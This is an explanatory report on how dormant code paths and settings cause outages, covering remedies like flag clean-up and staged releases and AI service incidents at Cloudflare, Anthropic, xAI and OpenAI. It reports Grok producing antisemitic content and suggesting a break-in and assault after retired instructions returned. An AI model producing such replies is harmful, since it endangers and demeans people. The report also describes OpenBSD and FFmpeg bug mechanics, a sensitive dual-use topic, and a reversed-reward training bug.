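Postmortems give a rough idea of how many outages dormant and regularly used paths caused, but the number of paths of each kind is usually unknown, and it can change which kind is riskier. Suppose a company's systems have 20,000 paths, and dormant ones caused eight of its last ten outages while regularly used ones caused the other two. If 18,000 paths are dormant, they caused about 0.44 outages per thousand paths, compared with 1 per thousand for regularly used paths. A dormant path would then be safer than a regularly used one, even though dormant paths caused four times as many outages in total. If only 4,000 are dormant, the rates are 2 and 0.125 per thousand, so a dormant path is 16 times as dangerous.

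Testing also affects which faults remain to cause outages. A fault in a heavily used path tends to show up in the first test or trial release, and programmers fix it before most users notice. Even if programmers made mistakes equally often everywhere, those that caused outages would therefore be mostly in rarely used code. The programmers of Hadoop, the project that includes HDFS and MapReduce, already tested their software by deliberately injecting errors, so Yuan and colleagues think the failures they studied were probably the ones such tests had missed.

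The storage company's records in the study by Xu and colleagues come closest to a real comparison. Delayed mistakes caused just under half of its customers' configuration problems but three-quarters of the severe ones, so a reported problem was about 3.3 times as likely to be severe if it came from a delayed mistake. The median delayed mistake also took about four times as long to diagnose as the median mistake that appeared at start-up.

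But these figures cover only mistakes that caused a reported problem. If every start-up mistake led to a report but fewer than about 30% of delayed mistakes did, a delayed mistake would be less likely than a start-up mistake to cause severe trouble. Customers probably correct many start-up mistakes without reporting them, which would make delayed mistakes look worse by comparison. The records are good evidence that delayed mistakes do more harm when they surface, but do not show how often delayed mistakes surface.

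Hochstein, on Surfing Complexity, sorts outages differently, grouping most major incidents under overload, networking and security. Microsoft's outage would count as overload, and those at AWS and 1.1.1.1 as networking. He adds that changes an organisation seldom makes are riskier, because its tools for them are less developed and its staff have less practice. This overlaps with the idea of a dormant path, but focuses on people doing unfamiliar work rather than on unused code. Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 fits both descriptions.

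A company could begin to measure the base rate itself by recording which branches and settings take effect in its live systems over a year, then checking after each outage whether the faulty one had run before and under what conditions. Flags would be an easy place to start, because programs such as Kubernetes and GitLab already list theirs. The company would need to include small incidents as well as large ones, and to count old flags that somebody switched on without trouble.

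## Which measures remove dormant paths or expose them before an outage?

Deleting unused code is the surest way to remove a dormant path, but it would have prevented only two of the ten outages, those at Knight and on Ariane 5. The others involved code or settings that somebody still needed or was about to need. For those, engineers have to test the path under realistic conditions, release changes slowly enough to notice trouble, or limit the damage when something fails. All of these measures involve changing a working system, which is itself risky. In February 2026, for example, Cloudflare caused an outage with a clean-up task written to make its network safer.

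### Deleting flags and code

Stale flags are the easiest place to start, because companies usually have a list of their flags. A flag is stale when its value no longer changes but the code still checks it. Piranha, a tool from the ride-hailing company Uber, takes the name of a stale flag and the value to keep. It replaces every check of the flag with that value, deletes the branch that can no longer run, and sends the edited code to the flag's author for approval. Between December 2017 and May 2019, it produced changes for 1,381 flags, 17% of Uber's total, and engineers accepted 65% of the changes without edits. Uber's *Introducing Piranha* gives several reasons to remove stale flags, including one similar to what happened at Knight, that an error in the system that manages the flags could make the old code run again. *A Lightweight Polyglot Code Transformation Language* (Ketkar, Ramos and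 colleagues, 2024) reports that a later version of the tool deleted 210,000 lines of dead code.

The main risk in removing a feature flag is keeping the wrong value. Suppose the code sets a flag to "off" by default, but the company's flag service has since turned it on for every customer. A tool that reads only the code would keep the old branch and delete the one customers are using. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash avoids this. Its system, built on Anthropic's Claude models, looks up each flag's live value and asks an engineer to confirm it before deleting anything.

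DoorDash had over 56,000 flags, 1,659 of them stale in May 2026, and was adding about 2,300 a month. In a trial on 50 stale flags, the system produced usable changes for 45 and left some dead code behind in the other five. It averaged 14 minutes and $4.79 per flag, whereas an engineer would need one or two hours. At that price, processing the whole backlog would cost about $8,000, plus the engineers' time to review the changes. Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from the 50 changes, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a bug rate of almost 6%, or nearly 100 faulty changes across the backlog.

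Other tools look for any unused code. Meta's SCARF maps references between pieces of code, adds records of what runs in the live service, and proposes deleting whatever nothing reaches. It needs the records because some links do not appear as ordinary references. For instance, a website may use a table to find the code for each web address, so only traffic logs show that nobody visits a page any more. According to Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023), SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines in five years, through more than 370,000 change requests.

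Google's equivalent, Sensenmann, identifies unused code from the log entry that each internal program writes when it runs. Norman (2023) reports that Sensenmann submits more than 1,000 deletions a week and has removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code. It has to ignore runs by automated tests, because otherwise any code with a test would count as in use.

Deletion also has to happen before a team reuses the flag that activated the old code. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in an earlier release and checked all eight servers before reusing the flag, a retail order could not have started the old routine.

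### Why usage logs cannot prove that code is unneeded

A log shows only what ran during the recording period, so it can miss code that is needed only in an emergency. For *How Much Does Unused Code Matter for Maintenance?*, Eder, Junker and colleagues recorded which parts of a business system at the reinsurer Munich Re ran over about two years. They found that 25% of its 25,390 methods (small named blocks of code) never ran.

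The researchers then asked one of the system's developers about 27 unused methods that programmers had nevertheless edited during that time. Only nine were unnecessary. Programmers had deleted or moved another four. The explanations for the rest included error handling and code for future use. This sample probably overstates how much unused code is worth keeping, since programmers have less reason to edit pointless code. Even so, a tool that deleted every method absent from the log would have removed error handlers along with the dead code.

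One of the unused methods was supposed to check data before the system stored it. Because nothing called the method, inconsistent data could enter the database. If a tool had deleted the method as dead code, the developers would have lost the clue that led them to the bug.

Before Meta deletes stored data, its SCARF system notifies the responsible team and then blocks all reads and writes for a set time (*Automating data removal*, 2023). Any program that still needs the data will fail while engineers can easily reverse the block. This works well for data that a program uses every week, but a month-long block would not expose a recovery routine that needs the data once in three years. Meta acknowledges that some mistaken code deletions have reached its live systems.

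Removing stale flags can also remove emergency controls. Google uses AI for this clean-up, and *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) defines stale flags as those whose value has not changed for a long time. A kill switch that nobody has needed for five years fits that definition. Engineers therefore need to record each flag's purpose when they create it, so that a later clean-up can keep the emergency controls.

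### Checks that make a fault appear sooner

A start-up check exposes a bad setting when an operator enters it, rather than when the program first needs it. If Squid had looked for its missing file when it started, the operator would have seen the mistake at once instead of after days of normal service. But a start-up check catches only errors that the program can detect. In June 2025, Cloudflare put valid addresses in the wrong topology, and a format check would have passed them.

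Testing every field with a real value, as CrowdStrike now does, exposes paths that a wildcard or a default would skip. This takes little work when a program has a few dozen fields and somebody has listed them all. The tests also need to include unusual values, such as blank or missing ones, because a policy with blank fields crashed Google's quota check.

Languages such as Rust make it harder to overlook a missing value, but Rust's `.unwrap()` shortcut assumes that the value is there and stops the program if it isn't. Its use led to Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, and Cloudflare has since banned it outside tests and build scripts. Another new rule requires services to check the state of the systems they depend on before processing anything. AI reviewers compare code changes with these rules and flag possible violations for a person to examine.

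Cloudflare says the rules would have stopped the code behind both of its late-2025 outages from being accepted. This is plausible for the November outage. But the December fault had been in the code for many years, so the rules would have prevented it only if they had existed when the code was written or if reviewers had gone back over old code.

### Sending out configuration in stages

Cloudflare's main technical change after the 2025 outages was a system called Snapstone. It packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, measures the service's health at each stage, and automatically reverses the change if something goes wrong. Teams can use it for control flags and for data files like the one that failed in November 2025.

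Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Changes to Workers, its service for running customers' own programs, reach free customers first. A bad change should affect only a small percentage of them before the system reverses it. Gradual releases can still be frequent, because a new one can start before the last has finished. Cloudflare started more than 50 for Workers in one week.

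Staged releases delay protection when an attack is under way. If a firewall rule goes out in four stages, five minutes apart, the last customers receive it 15 minutes after the first, and attackers who are already exploiting the weakness may harm some customers in that time. But Cloudflare's slow rule of 2019 and its kill switch of December 2025 both set off alarms within about three minutes, so a five-minute first stage would probably have exposed either fault, provided that the alarms measured that stage separately. A short delay gives most of the protection against faults that appear this quickly. Slower faults, such as memory leaks, need longer stages.

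Cloudflare has moved most, but perhaps not all, of its internal configuration changes to gradual release. Staff would rarely use any remaining fast route outside emergencies, so it would have the weakness that Howard described at AWS.

### Fallbacks, limits and practice

If a Cloudflare service receives configuration it cannot read, it should now keep using the last version that worked, an approach the company calls "fail stale". If no old version is available, the service either lets traffic through without the feature or blocks the traffic, depending on which does less harm. For the file that caused the November 2025 outage, Cloudflare would let traffic through.

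Falling back to the last good version of a file protects a service when the new file is unreadable, but a readable file with the wrong contents would replace the good one. The old version can also be out of date. Knight's engineers restored software that had worked for years, and it made things worse because the incoming orders had changed. The fallback is itself a rarely used path, so engineers need to test it by sending the service a broken file.

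Limits on a system's output, such as a cap on Knight's total positions, work even against faults nobody anticipated. They must be high enough for the busiest normal day and low enough to stop a runaway program in time. Limits can also disappear unnoticed, as Cloudflare's processor limit did in a refactoring before the 2019 outage. A regular test that exceeds the limit would reveal the loss.

Regular practice keeps recovery routines from becoming dormant. Before its resilience programme, Cloudflare gave emergency access to only a handful of people, who could reach few of its tools. The company held exercises with small teams before the larger drill in April 2026. Some organisations also deliberately break parts of a live system to check that it recovers, a practice called fault injection. But practice can also create risks, as in 2011, when test data left over from a recovery exercise caused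 Knight's loss.

### AI search for old bugs

AI models can now find faults that people and automated tests have missed for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model reads a program's source code, suggests possible weaknesses and runs the program to test them. The oldest bug in the paper was 27 years old and let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

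OpenBSD keeps a list of the stretches of data that another computer has not yet confirmed receiving. A single message could delete the only entry and then try to attach a new one after it, which made OpenBSD write to a null pointer and crash. Ordinary messages could not cause this, because one number in the message would have to be below one value and above a higher one. But OpenBSD compared these numbers by subtracting them, so an attacker could choose a number about two billion away from the normal range, which made the subtraction overflow and both comparisons come out true.

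Another bug was in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Since 2003, FFmpeg had used the number 65,535 to mark an empty position in a table that recorded which slice of a video frame each block belonged to. Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so no slice had that number. But given a frame with 65,536 slices, FFmpeg would treat an empty position as a real one. Carlini and colleagues write that a refactoring in 2010 turned this mistake into a vulnerability. Random testing and human reviewers had missed it for 16 years.

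The searches are fairly cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Most findings also prove to be real when checked. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and the model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real, a false-positive rate of 9.4%. They agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094 of the 1,752 (62.4%).

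An AI model can miss bugs, so a clean result from one model is weak evidence that a program is sound. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test in which the security company Echo ran three models on the same three open-source projects. Echo reduced their 446 findings to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false alarms and other findings that did not count. Only one of the 121 was found by all three models, and 100 were found by only one model. If each model were close to finding everything, their results would overlap far more.

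People still have to check and fix what the models find. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that each report takes hours to days to assess and that few include a fix. He considers AI great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether they matter for security. The Next Web reported that only 97 of the vulnerabilities from Anthropic's search had been patched by late May.

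Some of these bugs are of the kind that causes outages. OpenBSD's null pointer resembles the one that crashed Google's Service Control, and CrowdStrike's sensor also failed through a memory error. But Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. No such tool can confirm that a list of network locations contains the wrong addresses, and a model given only source code cannot detect that one server missed an update. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the issues, found in 25 projects, included silently disabled protections, which are the closest match to a dormant configuration fault. A search for disabled protections might have found Cloudflare's missing processor limit.

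### When the clean-up causes the outage

Fixing or removing an old fault means changing code that people may no longer understand, and AI does not remove this risk. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), an interview about research on AI-written repairs for security flaws, gives the main result in its title. DoorDash's better record probably reflects an easier task, since the value to keep was already known and its system had tests to check the result.

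Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026 began with an attempt to automate risky manual work. Some customers bring their own internet addresses, in blocks called prefixes, which Cloudflare announces to other networks. Staff removed prefixes by hand when customers asked. As part of the resilience programme, engineers wrote a task to regularly query the address database for prefixes awaiting deletion and delete them.

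*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) includes the faulty request, which contained the option `pending_delete` without a value. The database software applied the filter only if the option had a value, so it returned every prefix instead of the few awaiting deletion. The task then began to delete them all. This behavior was probably harmless until a program sent the option without a value.

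Cloudflare had tested the steps that a customer would follow, but not a task that changed customers' data on its own. The deletions started at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped them at 18:46. By then about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes, or 25%, had gone offline. The rest stayed online because the task worked through the list gradually. Some customers restored their own prefixes, but about 300 prefixes had also lost their settings, and Cloudflare did not finish restoring those until 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give the duration as 6 hours 7 minutes, although their timeline covers only 5 hours 7 minutes.

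Cloudflare plans a limit that stops changes that are too fast or too broad. The task withdrew about 22 prefixes a minute, so a limit of 50 withdrawals in ten minutes would have stopped it in less than three minutes, when about 1% of customer prefixes were offline.

The company declared the programme complete in May 2026, and the results so far are encouraging but limited. In August, Cloudflare's *Post Mortem*, its public list of postmortems, had nothing newer, but it also omitted the February outage. In November, outages.live's *Network disruption across multiple colocations in India* (2026) recorded degraded service in seven cities, and outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026) recorded a partial outage that did not affect cached files or security at the network's edge. Neither was a global failure like those of late 2025. But even if the programme had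 achieved nothing, the chance of seven months without a global outage would be e^(−7/12), or about 56%, assuming such outages happen at random once a year on average.

Clean-ups have activated or created faults elsewhere too. The rewrite at NATS dropped a check that nobody there knew about, and Anthropic exposed an old bug in its AI service by removing a workaround. Deletion can still be worthwhile, because when it breaks something in daily use, the failure usually appears soon, while engineers remember the change and can reverse it. Microsoft's engineers did not have this advantage with an update that was more than three months old.

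Deleting a safeguard is more dangerous, because the deletion has no effect until the rare event it handled occurs. At NATS, that event came about two years later. Before removing a safeguard, engineers can create the event in a test and compare how the old and new versions respond. NATS made such a comparison only after its outage.

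## Where have dormant paths caused failures in running AI services?

The best-documented cases happened at three companies in 2025. At Cloudflare, a change to database permissions produced a data file too large for the software around a bot-detection model. At Anthropic, engineers removed a workaround that had been hiding a bug in the code that picks each word of Claude's answers. At xAI, a code change brought back instructions that the company had retired from its Grok chatbot. In all three cases, the faults were in the ordinary software that supplied the AI models with data, ran them or gave them instructions, and the models did not change.

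### A warning from 2015

Machine-learning engineers have known about this risk since at least 2015. That year, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, cited Knight Capital's loss as a warning about leftover experiments. Technical debt is the later maintenance work that programmers create when they choose a quick solution.

Suppose a team wants to try a new way of ranking search results. The easiest method is to add a branch to the live program that runs the new ranking for some users, because the data feeds and servers are already in place. If the new ranking is no better, the team moves on but leaves the branch in the program. One unused branch is little trouble, but after years of experiments, programmers have to keep the program compatible with many of them and can no longer test how they all interact. Sculley and colleagues recommend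 reviewing the branches periodically to see which can be removed.

Knight is an imperfect example. The paper attributes the loss to "obsolete experimental codepaths", but Power Peg may never have been an experiment.

In another of the paper's examples, a shop changes its product numbers and, to ease the transition, gives its model both the old and the new ones. New products have only a new number, but the model continues to rely on the old numbers for some older products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions for those products get worse. The researchers suggest regularly testing the model without each input in turn, to find inputs it doesn't need. For a model with 60 inputs, that means evaluating 60 extra versions.

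They also estimate that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code. If so, most places where a dormant path could exist are outside the model.

### Cloudflare: a query that did not name its database

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began in the software that supplies its bot-detection model. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, calls it the company's worst since 2019. The model gives every request a bot score, which customers can use to block automated visitors. It bases the score on traits of the request, called features, which are listed in a feature file. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

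To build the file, a program queried a database system for the names of all the columns in a table called `http_requests_features`. The query did not specify which of the two databases, `default` or `r0`, to look in, and both had a table with that name. Until that day, the program could read only the column names in `default`, so the omission had made no difference.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers began giving users explicit access to the column names in `r0` as well, as part of work to make the system more secure and reliable. The request then returned names from both databases. With features A, B and C, for example, the program would have received A, B, C before the change and A, A, B, B, C, C after it.

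The software that handles web traffic reserved memory for up to 200 features, and the model used about 60. Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, writes that the change more than doubled the number of rows and that the bad file contained more than 200 features. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so either the request returned over three times as many rows as usual, or the file normally listed more features than the model used.

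The software detected that the file was too large and reported an error, but the next piece of code didn't handle the error and crashed. Only about 60 features were in use, so this path had probably never run in the live network. A test with 201 features would have exposed the bug.

Cloudflare released the permission change gradually, to one part of the database system at a time. This didn't protect customers, because each feature file went to the whole network no matter where the program had produced it. If a quarter of the database system had the new permissions, about one file in four would be bad, and each bad file would reach every location. The gradual release therefore made failures less frequent but didn't confine them to part of the network.

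It also made the cause harder to find. The network recovered whenever a good file arrived and failed again with the next bad one, which is unusual for an internal error. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, coincidentally went down too. Errors began at 11:28, and an automatic test detected them at 11:31. At 14:24 the engineers stopped producing new files, and by 14:30 they had sent an older, working one to the whole network. The last services recovered at 17:06.

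### One fault, two kinds of failure

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one, and the bad file affected both. The new version crashed and returned error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, which marked real visitors as bots. Customers who blocked bots blocked many of these visitors too, while customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

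The new version failed with errors that visitors and monitoring systems could detect, while the old version produced wrong scores without any errors. The new version's failure did more damage that day because it took whole websites offline. At 13:05 engineers reduced the harm by switching two internal services to the older software, although it had the same problem.

But the crash also made the fault obvious within three minutes. If all of Cloudflare's customers had still been on the old version, its error rate would have stayed normal, and the first sign might have been complaints from people who could not reach certain websites. Even those complaints would have depended on an arbitrary default score of zero. If the old software had given everyone the highest score instead, it would have let the bots in, and customers would have had less reason to complain.

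This kind of silent failure is fairly easy to detect if somebody thinks to check for it. Real traffic produces a range of bot scores, so an alert could fire when nearly all of them are the same. Such a check is much harder to write for a chatbot, because its answers are supposed to differ and it sometimes makes mistakes even when the system is working normally.

### Anthropic: a workaround that hid a second bug

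In August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults, including a dormant bug in the code that chooses words.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and separate code picks one. Anthropic's code uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and then picks one at random according to their probabilities.

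The table uses invented figures for the next token after "The capital of France is", with a threshold of 0.99.

| Next token | Probability from the model | Chance of selection normally | Chance if the code loses the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.90 | 91% | 0% |
| the | 0.05 | 5% | 50% |
| a | 0.04 | 4% | 40% |
| All others | 0.01 | 0% | 10% |

In the last column, the model calculates the same probabilities as before, but the code can no longer pick the most probable token. The answer may still end up correct ("the city of Paris"), or it may end up wrong.

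Anthropic had first seen a similar problem in December 2024, when the code running on Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the code should always pick the most likely one. The engineers added a workaround.

The cause was a difference in rounding. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, could convert some steps to a more precise 32-bit format to make them faster. A compiler flag, on by default, allows this. For example, the most likely token might have a probability of 0.4012, which the 16-bit format stores as about 0.4004. If one step records the highest probability as 0.4012 and another searches for a 16-bit value at least that high, the search finds none. Anthropic has not published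 the real values, but it confirms that steps with different precision could differ on which token was most likely.

On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic released new code that corrected the rounding problem and removed the workaround. The engineers had found a real root cause and thought they had dealt with the problem, but the workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a fast way of finding the most likely tokens.

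Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so it splits each across dozens, and ranking every token exactly requires the chips to exchange a lot of data. The approximate method is faster because it allows mistakes among the least likely tokens, which rarely matter. The compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, and it could drop the most likely token. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together).

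In dependability theory's terms, the workaround had kept the error from becoming a failure for about eight months. Anthropic's engineers, unlike those at NATS, knew about the protection they were removing, but they judged it by the problem it was meant to solve. Finding out what else it did would have required comparing the code's output with and without it, across many batch sizes and models.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed it

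The other two faults took effect as soon as Anthropic released them, so neither was a dormant path. A routing error from 5 August sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A misconfiguration from 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Because the three faults had different symptoms and affected different models and hardware, they looked from outside like random deterioration.

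Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks (standard sets of questions), safety tests, speed tests and a trial on a small group of users. It acknowledges that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. It also acknowledges that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so one bad token may not change the final answer.

Rough figures for the routing error show how much noise matters. The error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose that the model normally answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and that misrouting spoils half of the correct answers it affects. The score then falls by

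0.80 × 0.008 × 0.5 = 0.0032, or about 0.3 percentage points.

With 500 questions, the standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points, so a drop of 0.3 points is too small to detect. To detect it reliably, Anthropic would need roughly 250,000 questions for each version. In the worst hour, on 31 August, misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, which would lower the score by 6.4 points. A benchmark might detect that drop, but only if its questions went through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

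The compiler bug was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited access to conversations that users had not reported, so engineers often could not examine the bad answers.

Users' reports provided evidence of faults that the tests had missed. The early complaints looked like normal variation, but by late August they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. Anthropic first found the compiler bug's effects in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It then found that reports about Claude Opus 3 matched these effects, and reversed the change for that model on 12 September. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Anthropic's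 *Model output quality* (2025), the official incident record, credits detailed reports from users with helping to isolate the faults.

The engineers eventually reproduced the compiler bug in a short program that gave the correct result on an ordinary processor, and sent the program to the compiler's developers. They also found that exact top-k was no longer much slower than the approximate version, so they switched to the exact one. Anthropic had kept using the risky approximation after most of the reason for it had gone, much as Cloudflare had with its old regular-expression engine.

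InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who criticized Anthropic's "apparent absence of unit tests" and thought that the company's answer was simply more evaluations. He has a point, because a test that compares approximate top-k with exact top-k has a known right answer and would fail if even one top token were missing, while no benchmark is that sensitive. But a small test might well have passed, because the bug appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations. The comparison would have had to run inside the full system, at the batch sizes that customers' traffic produced.

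InfoQ also quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth the trouble. Using several kinds of hardware creates more places for faults, but it could also help to find them. The compiler bug affected only TPUs, so Anthropic could have sent the same prompts to other chips and compared the token probabilities. These normally differ slightly between chips, but a missing top token would stand out.

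### xAI: instructions that came back

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of the social network X can mention @grok in a post and receive a public reply. Like most chatbots, Grok has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company sends to the model with the user's message. The instructions are in plain English, but they act as configuration because they change the chatbot's behaviour without changing the model.

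At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that prepares these messages. According to xAI (2025), the update unexpectedly added a set of instructions that the company had withdrawn from use. Over the following hours, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and endorsed antisemitic conspiracy theories. Jewish Insider reported that it also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's home and sexually assaulting him. xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and switched @grok off at about 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update.

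The old text had 11 lines, many of them harmless, such as an instruction not to include links. To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the text and compared the replies (a method called ablation), and it blamed three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. In a thread that already contained hateful posts, these lines led Grok to continue in the same style.

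On this account, the incident is the closest AI counterpart to Power Peg, since both companies retired something without deleting it, then accidentally reactivated it while changing other code. xAI does not explain how long the instructions had been unused or what the update was for. It describes testing Grok's system prompt before release, but those tests could not have covered these lines unless they ran on the complete message that reached the model after the update.

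Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend. The new version included the instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". If this change contributed, the failure came partly from a deliberate decision that took effect at once, rather than entirely from a dormant path.

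The timing supports xAI's account, because the worst replies came on the day after the code update rather than straight after the weekend. But the deprecated lines may have done so much harm only in combination with the new one, a possibility xAI's statement does not address. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that Grok produced some of the Nazi references without any prompting, which an instruction to match the tone of other posts cannot fully explain.

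In a letter to members of Congress, xAI's head of legal affairs stressed that the model itself was unaffected. This is compatible with the lawmakers' suspicion that the replies reflected patterns in the model's training data. None of the 11 lines mentions Hitler or Jewish people, so that content had to come from users' posts or from what the model had learned, and the old instructions may only have triggered it.

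Nothing in xAI's statement suggests a crash or a technical error, and the usual measures of service health, such as response times and error rates, were probably normal all day. The failure became obvious because the replies were public and shocking. If the old instructions had made Grok only slightly less accurate, they might have stayed in place for weeks, as Anthropic's faults did.

### Which failures of 2026 fit the pattern?

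Several outages at OpenAI came from ordinary misconfiguration. On 12 February 2026, a routine release deleted a setting that ChatGPT needed to route requests, and the share of successful conversation requests fell by about 35%. The service recovered within 20 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). On 14 July, a routing change sent too much traffic to too few servers, and OpenAI took about 40 minutes to correct it (OpenAI, 2026). Neither outage involved a dormant path, because the changes themselves were wrong and caused problems immediately.

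The outage of 3 February is a little closer to a dormant-path failure. OpenAI had added a new way of storing its feature flag values, which worked in internal tests but failed in the live service, where it produced an unexpected type of data (OpenAI, 2026). The new code failed as soon as it went live, so it was inadequately tested rather than dormant. Engineers used the flag that controlled it as a kill switch, and turning it off ended most of the disruption.

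A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, took effect only when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. The tool normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning and sends it back with each new request, so that the model has a record of why it made each change. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released an update that was supposed to save money by deleting the old reasoning once when the user returned. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the tool instead deleted all but the latest reasoning at every later step of the session.

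Suppose a programmer returns from lunch and asks for three changes in a row. By the third, the tool has discarded the reasoning behind the first, so Claude may repeat or contradict its own work. Users did complain that it had become forgetful and repetitive.

A test that finishes in less than an hour cannot expose this bug unless it simulates the delay. The update passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions of the tool's command-line version. Anthropic fixed it after 15 days. The company later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

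This path was dormant only for the first hour or so of each session, since users take breaks every day. The same report also traces complaints to a lower default for how long Claude reasons and to an instruction to keep its answers short. Both were deliberate changes that turned out badly, and neither involved a dormant path.

The strongest candidate from 2026 is the second of two outages at OpenAI on 25 July. The first was an ordinary misconfiguration in which a new routing configuration was incompatible with the running version of an internal service. From 1:59 a.m. Pacific time, some users could not log in or use ChatGPT. Engineers restored the old configuration by 2:50 a.m. and tried to block the new one, but OpenAI (2026) found that a separate, undetected bug in its deployment system kept the block from working properly. At 4:24 a.m. an automated process reinstalled the bad configuration,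 disrupting service for another 34 minutes.

A deployment block matters only when a bad change is waiting to go out, so a fault in it can go unnoticed, as the fault in Cloudflare's kill switch did. OpenAI does not report how old the bug was or whether earlier blocks had worked. In another OpenAI incident, a circuit breaker, which halts an operation to prevent further damage, had paused part of the system that schedules computing work. OpenAI attributes the resulting failures, which lasted about 30 minutes, to an interaction between the automated systems that allocate computing capacity to its models. The circuit breaker may be another safety mechanism with an untested side effect, but the published explanation doesn't establish whether the systems had interacted in this state before.

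## Can faults in training and testing change an AI model unnoticed?

Yes, a training fault can change a model unnoticed, because training usually continues without an error message and produces a working model that has learned something its developers did not intend. Faults in testing can then hide the unintended change. Unlike training faults, the serving faults at Cloudflare, Anthropic and xAI were in the software around a model, so engineers could repair the service without changing the model.

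### Why a wrong target rarely causes a crash

During training, a model repeatedly produces outputs, and the training program calculates a number that rates each one. An optimiser then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve the next rating. If a fault makes the program calculate the wrong rating, the result is still a valid number, unlike the stray memory address that crashed CrowdStrike's sensor, so the optimiser keeps adjusting the weights towards the wrong target.

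*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an early case at OpenAI. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the optimiser makes highly rated attempts more likely. The rating, called the reward, combined a score based on people's preferences with a penalty for drifting too far from natural language. While refactoring the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

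Reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the bug reversed both the penalty and the whole sum containing it. This assumption fits the result.

| Text | Preference score | Penalty | Intended reward | Reward with the whole sum reversed | Reward with the penalty's sign reversed too |
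|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and good | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Fluent and bad | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |

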